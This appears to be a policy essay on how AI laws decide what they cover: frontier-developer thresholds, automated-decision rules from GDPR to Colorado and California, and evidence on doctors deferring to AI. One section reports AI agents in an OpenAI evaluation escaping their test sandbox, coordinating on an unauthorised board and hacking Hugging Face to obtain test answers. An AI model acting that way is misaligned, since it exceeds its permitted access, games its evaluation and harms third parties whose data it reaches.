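The state laws could disappear for reasons unrelated to how they are written. Congress rejected a ban on state AI regulation in 2025. Later that year, 36 state attorneys general opposed a similar provision proposed for a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review.

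So far the states have kept legislating. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) discusses how California should implement SB 53. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets developers report incidents under a federal scheme if the state accepts that scheme as equivalent. If Congress replaced these laws with a weaker one, that would be political repeal, like the end of the Biden order, and wouldn't show that the company test had aged badly.

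### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be trying to get the answers to the test, and that they accessed five customer datasets.

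SB 53 applies to OpenAI, which is plainly a large frontier developer. But the law didn't cover the incident, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. The problem was the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which generally requires a death or injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The agents certainly got around OpenAI's controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived anyone or made a catastrophe more likely.

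Legislators could fix this by rewriting one definition, without changing either threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. The EU's compute-based duties may not have applied either, because OpenAI hadn't released the models.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 under much more general laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim depends on how a company trained a model or how much it earns. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, fine it $2,500 for each violation and make it give up any resulting profits. OpenAI says that the state has singled it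 out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The lawsuit is decent evidence for Dickinson's view that general law can handle new technology, though no court has ruled on it yet. But general law mostly applies after harm has occurred. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27. Under a reporting law with a wider definition, the state could have learned of such incidents earlier.

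### Harm without a decision

Role-based rules had almost nothing to apply to. European data-protection law didn't fit, because the agents weren't deciding anything about a person. The agents also hadn't taken over a job from a reviewer, pilot or commander. Nobody at OpenAI was responsible for deciding whether to break into Hugging Face, because nobody was supposed to do it.

The same is true of many other harms from AI. Boone notes that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging that it gave people dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia. A chatbot that does this hasn't taken over anyone's authority. The thefts and sabotage that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan don't involve a decision reserved for a human either.

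SB 53 contains one role-based phrase that fits the break-in well. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". But the phrase describes how the harm comes about, and the law still requires casualties or damage on a huge scale. The condition is also slightly odd, since an attack might not qualify if an engineer was supposed to be watching but wasn't paying attention.

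A legislature could require a human decision, for example by making a named person approve any agent's access to outside computers. A regulator could then penalise a developer whose agents connected without approval, but the rule wouldn't have stopped these agents, which had bypassed the controls and wouldn't have requested approval. Texas made the owner of a driverless car's driving system the car's legal operator, and a similar law could make developers answerable for whatever their agents do. That would be closer to a company-based rule, because it would make the company responsible without requiring a human to decide anything.

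### The four tests

Company tests have had little time to age, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the RAISE Act hasn't taken effect. OpenAI fell under the company test without anyone having to establish which model had escaped or how much computation went into it. The incident's exclusion isn't a sign of ageing, because the same definition would have excluded it on the day Newsom signed the law. Company tests are more likely to age by missing small firms, as those firms get access to abilities that once needed a large budget.

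A revenue of $500 million will mean much the same in ten years, apart from inflation. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test is less durable. As general-purpose models become ordinary components, it may become unclear whether a carmaker that trains its own assistant is doing "covered" research.

Neither state has yet had to change a figure because technology overtook it. New York replaced its original trigger before the law took effect, mainly to match California. The first real evidence on how well the figures are kept up to date will come after January 1, when California's legislators will have the Department of Technology's advice and can act on it or leave the figures alone.

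Spending on general-purpose AI is harder to check than audited revenue, since a large technology company may report one total for all its research, and outsiders can't see what it plans to spend. Once a law covers a company, regulators still depend on that company for information about what its models do. California's investigators had to question and subpoena OpenAI after the break-in was already public.

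## Laws on automated decisions about people

Software usually does part of the work when a bank refuses a loan or an employer rejects an applicant. It may only retrieve the file, or it may score the person, recommend a refusal and send the letter. A law meant to protect people from automated decisions therefore has to specify how large a part the software must play before the law applies. If the law covers only decisions made without a human, a company can avoid it by adding a person who contributes nothing to the decision. Covering every decision that software helps with would bring in nearly all office decisions.

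Laws on automated decisions about people come closer than any other AI law to a purely role-based trigger, because they depend on who or what makes the decision. Since 1995, courts and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tried at least seven wordings of that trigger, mostly to fix an earlier one.

### Solely automated decisions

France's data-protection law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's conduct even partly on a computer profile, while companies and government offices only had to avoid using one as the sole basis for a decision. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 applied the weaker rule to everybody. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and was "based solely on automated processing" meant to evaluate things like their creditworthiness or performance at work.

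In 1992, the European Commission warned that human decision-makers may give too much weight to a computer's result because it looks objective, and so abdicate their responsibility. A rule about decisions based solely on automated processing doesn't obviously cover this kind of rubber-stamping, and that gap existed before the technology changed.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, kept the word "solely". Under its Article 22, a company may let a machine alone make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

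A company could avoid these rules by having an employee make the final decision. In 2014, under the German law implementing the directive, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that credit scoring counted as an automated decision only if the lender acted on the score without examining the case further. The national data-protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines adopted in 2017. They wrote that a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

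Applying this rule requires evidence of what the human reviewer actually did. Uber told Dutch courts that employees in Kraków checked its software's fraud alerts before the company shut drivers out of the app. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found in 2023 that the employees' role was little more than symbolic. Neither the law nor Uber's account of its procedure had changed between the two rulings.

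### When a credit score is the decision

In consumer credit, the human reviewer often works for a different company from the one that runs the software. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will pay their debts and sells the figure to banks, shops and phone companies. A woman whom the court papers call OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender a bad report. She asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

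The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in December 2023. It held that "decision" in Article 22 is a broad word that can include calculating a probability, and the calculation was plainly automated. The score also affected people significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost every case when the score was low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

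The Court was mainly concerned about who would have to explain the result. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if the person never objects.

The ruling improved the coverage of Article 22 but made its meaning less certain. Whether SCHUFA has made a decision now depends on how its customers use the score. The same score can be a decision when one lender refuses everyone below a cut-off, but only information when another treats it as one factor among ten. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers had told it the score was important but usually not decisive on its own. Borrowers can't check that, and a regulator would have to examine how each lender uses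 the score.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency applied to their data. Showing how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a formula is not. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling lets customers find out which facts counted against them, but not how heavily the phone company relied on the credit check.

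### The British and European rewrites

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new text, in force since February 2026, still uses "solely" but defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful has to consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

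The definition mostly writes the authorities' 2017 guidelines into statute. Parliament changed what companies must do much more than it changed which decisions the law covers. A British company no longer needs a contract, an authorising law or consent before it automates an important decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. It can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using data, provided that it tells people about the decision, lets them respond, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. Privacy campaigners disliked this change, understandably, but it gives companies less reason to hire a token reviewer, because they gain less by pretending that a human decided when they can legally automate the decision openly.

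The European Commission proposed a similar but milder change in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The draft would have turned Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also have specified that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data-protection authorities also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

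The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council, seem to have agreed with the critics about the structure. Their first draft, in February 2026, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Their May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) amended Article 22 but again worded it as a right. Its preamble apparently still accepts that a company may automate a decision that a human could have made. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, but Parliament has no position yet, so none of these changes are law, as Rijo reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

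The Commission and the Council both kept the word "solely" in these drafts and argued about the exceptions. EU legislators have already stopped relying on the word in other laws. Their 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, covers systems that "take or support" decisions about people who work through apps. The AI Act exempts some systems in sensitive fields such as hiring from the high-risk category if, among other conditions, they don't materially influence the outcome of decisions.

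### New York City's hiring law

New York City set a lower threshold in 2021 with Local Law 144, which covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" its own discretion in hiring or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. There was reason to be suspicious of such software. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tested an AI interview app by answering entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for her English.

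The audit compares how often the software favours each group. If it passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's impact ratio is

24 ÷ 30 = 0.8

American discrimination lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can keep using software with a low ratio as long as it publishes the figure.

The city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law, narrowed the meaning of "assist" before enforcement began in July 2023. Under its rules, the software's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other single factor, or overrule conclusions that the employer reached in other ways. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 30%, an interview 35% and a written test 35%, the law doesn't cover the software, although its score may well settle most of the close cases.

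Very few employers published audit results or notices to applicants. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black could find audit results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites and job postings of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (under 5%) and 13 notices (just over 3%).

These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software "substantially assists" its recruiters. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may have concluded that its recruiters still have enough say, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, and the study's title refers to this difficulty. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, and *Null Compliance* suggests that employers' discretion may explain this too. An employer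 with an embarrassing result has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

The city did no better at finding violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the department in December 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one instance of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17. The department mostly waited for complaints, which was unlikely to work because applicants who don't know that software ranked them won't complain about it. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

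The law's problems had little to do with ageing. From the first month, employers could argue that it did not cover them, even though the software they used was already on sale when the city council passed the law.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's first law covered AI systems with even less influence over a decision. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026). It applied to any "high-risk AI system", which it defined largely by role, as one that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, an important decision about someone's job, home, loan, education, insurance, health care or the like. A substantial factor was any AI output that assisted the decision and could alter it. A recruiter who glanced at a score and ignored it would probably have been using a high-risk system, because the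 score could have changed the recruiter's mind.

Nobody ever had to comply with Colorado's AI Act. Governor Polis signed it with public misgivings, businesses lobbied against it, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws singled it out. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the Act, arguing among other things that it violated the company's freedom of speech, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Klamann wrote in the Denver Post that it softened the earlier law and ended "a two-year tug-of-war".

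The repeal was political, like the end of the Biden order, because technology can't have overtaken a law that never applied to anyone. Critics had a fair point about the law's breadth, but it was as true in 2024 as in 2026.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It replaces the term "high-risk AI system" in the state's 2024 law with "automated decision-making technology" that companies use to "materially influence" an important decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law firm ZwillGen considers this somewhat narrower than the 2024 test, which also covered software that was merely capable of affecting the outcome.

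Holland & Knight (2026) also calls the new standard more precise, which seems only partly right. A company has to notify people before it uses the software, when it can't yet know whether the output will affect a given decision. Afterwards, someone would have to establish what the recruiter would have done without the ranking. The attorney general may adopt presumptions and examples to make this easier, and will probably need to.

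The legislature cut the duties much more than it narrowed the trigger. It replaced duties of care, risk assessments and notices to the attorney general with a system of notices to the public (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). After an adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to explain what part the software played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". These rights extend to job applicants, whom Colorado's general privacy law mostly leaves out, as Ogletree Deakins notes, but they don't include a right to opt out.

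The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, such as the application itself
- have training for the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors.

A company can document the training and the information, but it is much harder to prove that a reviewer doesn't "default" to the software. The best evidence would be how often reviewers overturn its output, but the Act gives no figure, and a low rate might only mean that the software is good.

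In Britain, the rules don't apply if a person is meaningfully involved before the decision is made. Colorado's Act provides for careful human review after the decision, as a remedy, and ZwillGen points out that the Act has no general exemption for decisions that a human reviewed. A company could still argue that its software doesn't materially influence the decision if someone studies every output alongside the inputs and reaches an independent judgment.

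### Spreadsheets and summaries

A trigger this wide needs exceptions, and Colorado wrote many of them in technical terms. The Act excludes fourteen kinds of technology, including calculators, databases and spell-checkers. It also excludes spreadsheets if a person does the analysis and the spreadsheet doesn't use machine learning, "foundation models, or large language models". The 2024 Act had a similar list, but its exceptions didn't apply when the tool was a substantial factor in a decision, so they hardly mattered. The new list doesn't have that condition.

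A role-based law therefore now depends partly on what sort of software a company uses. An employer that ranks applicants in an ordinary spreadsheet, using a formula that adds up their exam grades and years of experience, has a decent argument that the Act doesn't apply. An employer that gets the same ranking from a language model has no such argument, even though the effect on applicants is the same. Spreadsheet programs already come with AI assistants, so companies will also have to work out whether a spreadsheet "uses" a language model when somebody asked the assistant to write one formula.

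Another exclusion covers tools that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. This sensibly leaves out office software, but a language model that condenses a ten-page application into five lines can omit the applicant's best job, and a recruiter may then reject the applicant without seeing a score or a ranking. New York City's phrase "simplified output" raises a similar doubt, since its drafters in 2021 didn't have to think about software that writes persuasive paragraphs. If any part of these two laws ages quickly, it will probably be the assumption that tools influence decisions through a number, a label or a recommendation.

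### California's narrower test

California's privacy regulator chose a trigger much closer to Article 22. Its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 1, 2027, cover technology that "replaces" or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Substantially replacing it means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

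An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. The regulator deleted the phrase in 2025, after businesses complained and Governor Newsom urged caution. A year later, under similar pressure, Colorado's legislature narrowed the test for when its law applies.

California's Civil Rights Council chose a broader definition than the one in the state's privacy rules. Its employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision making", so the same hiring software can be an automated decision system under discrimination law but not under privacy law. The inconsistency is defensible. The discrimination rules mostly make employers answer for biased results, which they already had to do, so a broad definition adds little burden. The privacy rules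 require businesses to notify people in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out, which would be burdensome if it applied to every tool that helps somebody decide.

### One ranked list under seven tests

Suppose a company receives 500 applications for a job. Its software scores each one out of 100 and ranks them, and the recruiter sees the top 20 first. The recruiter's final click invites those 20 to an interview and rejects everybody else. For the applicant in 300th place, the table compares a recruiter who clicks without opening a file with one who reads all 500 files, with the ranking on screen, before clicking.

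| Test | Recruiter opens no files | Recruiter reads all 500 files |
|---|---|---|
| "Based solely on automated processing" (1995 directive and GDPR) | Covered, if the court sees the click as symbolic | Not covered |
| "Draws strongly" (GDPR since the SCHUFA ruling) | Covered, and the ranking itself may be the decision | Covered only if the ranking still largely settles the result |
| "No meaningful human involvement" (Britain) | Covered | Not covered |
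| "Substantially assist or replace" (New York City) | Covered | Covered only if the score outweighs every other factor or can overrule the recruiter |
| "Substantial factor" (Colorado 2024, never applied) | Covered | Covered, because the ranking could have changed the result |
| "Materially influence" (Colorado from 2027) | Covered | Depends on whether the ranking changed the result |
| "Replace or substantially replace" (California from 2027) | Covered | Not covered, if the recruiter understands the scores and can depart from them |

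All seven tests cover a recruiter who opens no files, at least if someone can prove it, and they differ only over recruiters who read the files. Most recruiters fall in between. A conscientious one might spend two days on the top 20 files and never open the other 480. The company could accurately describe this as substantial human involvement in the hiring round, but no human had any part in rejecting the applicant ranked 300th. Article 22 protects individuals, so a court should look at that applicant's rejection separately.

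The applicant's protections also vary a lot. In Berlin, the employer could reject people this way only under one of Article 22's exceptions. In London, it could do so but would have to offer human intervention. In New York, the applicant would get a notice and a published audit, which may help future applicants more than this one. In Denver, the applicant could ask for a human to reconsider. If all 480 asked and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take 80 hours, and the employer might argue that this isn't commercially reasonable.

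### How well the triggers have lasted

The word "solely" made the rule too narrow from the start, and technology has since increased both the number of decisions it covers and the number it misses. In 1995 few companies let a computer decide alone about a person, so the rule rarely applied. Now many do, and a fully automated refusal of credit or work is the case the drafters described. But software has also become part of a huge number of decisions that humans formally make, and only the SCHUFA ruling brought some of those within Article 22. Colorado's "substantial factor" test would have covered nearly all of them, along with many other decisions that didn't need a law.

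Of the seven phrases, only "solely" is precise, and judges had to loosen it to make it useful. "Meaningful", "strongly", "substantially" and "materially" are no vaguer now than when lawmakers and judges chose them. Companies will also still be able to recognise what these words describe in twenty years, which is doubtful for Colorado's phrase "foundation models".

The EU has kept the word "solely" in its rule on automated decisions for 31 years, while American officials have repeatedly revised their export limits on computers. But the authorities' guidelines and two major rulings have done much of what amendments to the EU rule would have done, and an amendment is now pending. Britain has rewritten its version once. Colorado's legislature replaced its test for which decisions are covered before the law applied to anyone, and New York City and California narrowed their tests while writing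 the rules. Most of the American revisions came from lobbying and a change in political mood, and very few came from new technology.

The weakest point of all these laws is that compliance is hard to check. The evidence is what the recruiter was thinking or what the company's records show, and the people the law protects usually see neither. New York City's department missed most of the likely violations that the comptroller's staff found among the same 32 companies. Colorado's legislature set aside $46,190 to enforce its new law in the first year, assuming the work would take four-tenths of one employee. It allowed only the attorney general to enforce the law.

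Language models have made it harder to tell whether a person made the decision. A reviewer's written reasons used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had weighed the case, because writing them took thought. A language model can now produce convincing reasons for each of 480 rejections in a few minutes, so an investigator who finds a full file learns little about who decided. Even a recruiter who opens every file may simply go along with the ranking, a possibility that experiments on human reviewers have tested.

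## Whether human reviewers still decide

Long before language models, many American states required a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer could refuse it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, software came to choose which claims to refuse, and doctors kept signing the refusals. In two months of 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The legal requirement hadn't changed and the doctors did sign, but it is hard to say that they were deciding anything.

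### Cigna's signatures

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. Software compared claims with the list and sent the mismatches to a company doctor, who rejected them in batches with an electronic signature, without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that rejecting fifty claims took about ten seconds.

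At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, but at ten minutes each they would have taken 50,000 hours, the work of about 150 doctors working full time for the two months.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The patient, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Few patients go that far, and Cigna expected only about 5% to appeal.

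Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody went without care because the reviews happen after treatment. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

The software was a list, more than a decade old, and involved nothing that people would now call AI. It mattered because it made refusing a claim cheaper. Ordinarily a nurse and then a doctor reviewed a claim before it was refused, which could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. The review requirement therefore protected patients partly by being expensive, which its drafters probably never thought about. Cigna had been paying every claim for one test for nerve damage without review. When it considered adding the test to the list, it estimated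 that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. The two bodies that accredit health insurers opened investigations, and a congressional committee asked Cigna for its memos on whether the system was legal. A former executive said the company's lawyers had approved the system. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to continue.

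### California's Physicians Make Decisions Act

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which its supporters call the Physicians Make Decisions Act, bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed professional may decide that, and according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024), the professional must decide each member's case individually. The law has applied to health plans, disability insurers and their contractors since January 2025.

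Insurers can still use AI to help decide whether care is medically necessary. Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised* explains that the professional must have reviewed the patient's medical history and other records, and that a refusal can't rest solely on the software's conclusion. The software must also base its output on specified information and be fair to patients. A health plan that wilfully breaks these rules commits a crime.

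The law's wording should last well as technology changes. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna's list would count as much as a language model. It also addresses the main problem at Cigna, because a doctor who never opens the file hasn't reviewed the records. But it sets no minimum time for a review. A language model can now condense a patient's records into a paragraph and draft the refusal, and a doctor could read both in under a minute and sign. The old rules were written when someone had to read through the records, so the question of whether such a doctor had "reviewed" them didn't arise.

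### Software that advises doctors

In clinics, American law uses the doctor's role to decide which software the government regulates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including software that helps diagnose or treat disease. In December 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, the software must meet four conditions:

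- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines
- it supports or makes recommendations to a professional, rather than to a patient
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The first condition is capability-based and the last is role-based. Software with the same job can therefore be classified differently. The guidance, issued on January 29, 2026, gives paired examples.

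| FDA leaves the software alone | FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the scan itself |
| Suggests a care plan for chronic back pain | Suggests one for back pain after an accident |

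The 24-hour and accident examples reflect a worry about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Under the guidance, software for urgent decisions can't qualify for the exemption, on the assumption that a doctor in a hurry has no time to check its reasoning.

The FDA has changed how it interprets the statute, though the statute itself has stayed the same. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* reports that the agency's 2022 guidance was much narrower than its 2019 draft. The 2026 version loosened it again. Software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options still falls outside the exemption, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. The agency also moved most of its concern about urgency from the third condition to the fourth, though National Law Review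 reports that some of the old language remains, possibly by mistake.

All four conditions depend on what the maker intends. A maker meets the fourth by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in trials, and by pointing out missing information about the patient. The exemption relies on doctors using this information, but the law only requires someone to offer it, so the software stays exempt even if doctors follow every recommendation without reading any of it.

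### Doctors who get wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that tested whether doctors would follow wrong suggestions from an AI. It took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

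Doctors whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their average includes three cases in which the advice was sound, so the loss on the other three was presumably about twice as large. It also includes doctors who never saw the advice, since only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

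An experiment with 27 radiologists produced a much larger effect. They read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this research, reports how often the radiologists rated mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right and when they were wrong.

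| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A real product that was wrong 12 times in 40 wouldn't stay on the market for long, so these figures don't predict what happens in hospitals. Rarer errors would do less harm in total, but they might be harder to catch, because a radiologist who has seen the software read 500 scans correctly has little reason to doubt its next reading.

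Explaining the advice doesn't reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the software showed visually what it had relied on. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding that is harder to reconcile with the FDA's fourth condition. The software in that study answered dermatology questions and cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports, which is about the best way to let a doctor review the basis for a recommendation. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions alone, then saw the software's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own.

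The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor had been right and the software was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the cited sources backed the software, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so the study can't establish that the citations caused the difference. But it suggests that showing doctors the basis for a wrong answer can make it more convincing.

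Overall, when the doctors in that study had started out right, they resisted wrong advice about 65% of the time, so they were far from rubber-stamping it. The evidence suggests that human review catches some errors but misses many, and that nobody can tell how many just from knowing that a review took place.

### Reviewers who are less accurate than the software

All these experiments treat the doctor as the safeguard against the machine's mistakes. This makes less sense if the doctor makes more mistakes than the machine.

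In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which asks questions and orders tests step by step as a doctor would. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), had found the system four times as accurate as physicians, so letting physicians look things up removed a good part of its advantage.

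The cases were simulated, the physicians worked alone without specialist colleagues, and the study didn't measure patient outcomes. The 47-point gap is still large enough to take seriously. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

Suppose a doctor reviews the system's answers to 100 such cases, and 17 of the answers are wrong. If the doctor corrects half of those, the review improves overall accuracy only if the doctor wrongly overrules fewer than 8.5 of the 83 correct answers, or about one in ten. That may be difficult for someone who would have got 64 of the 100 wrong on their own, though not impossible, because recognising a good answer is easier than thinking of one.

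Studies suggest that doctors working with AI often fall short of this. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it, so the doctors who did presumably ignored a good deal of correct advice. Figures from Chanda and colleagues imply that their software was right on 168 (87.5%) of the 192 questions for which three doctors rated the sources. Doctors scored 82.6% with its help, so they would probably have done better by copying its answers. According to Medical Economics, a review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI didn't beat AI alone. The article blames experts' distrust of algorithms and the loss of skills that doctors stop practising.

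Reviewers make two kinds of mistakes, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, and a law that tells them to use their own judgment may reduce one only by increasing the other. When Congress wrote the exemption in 2016, it was clearly safer for a doctor not to rely primarily on software. For the hardest diagnoses, relying primarily on software may now be better for the patient.

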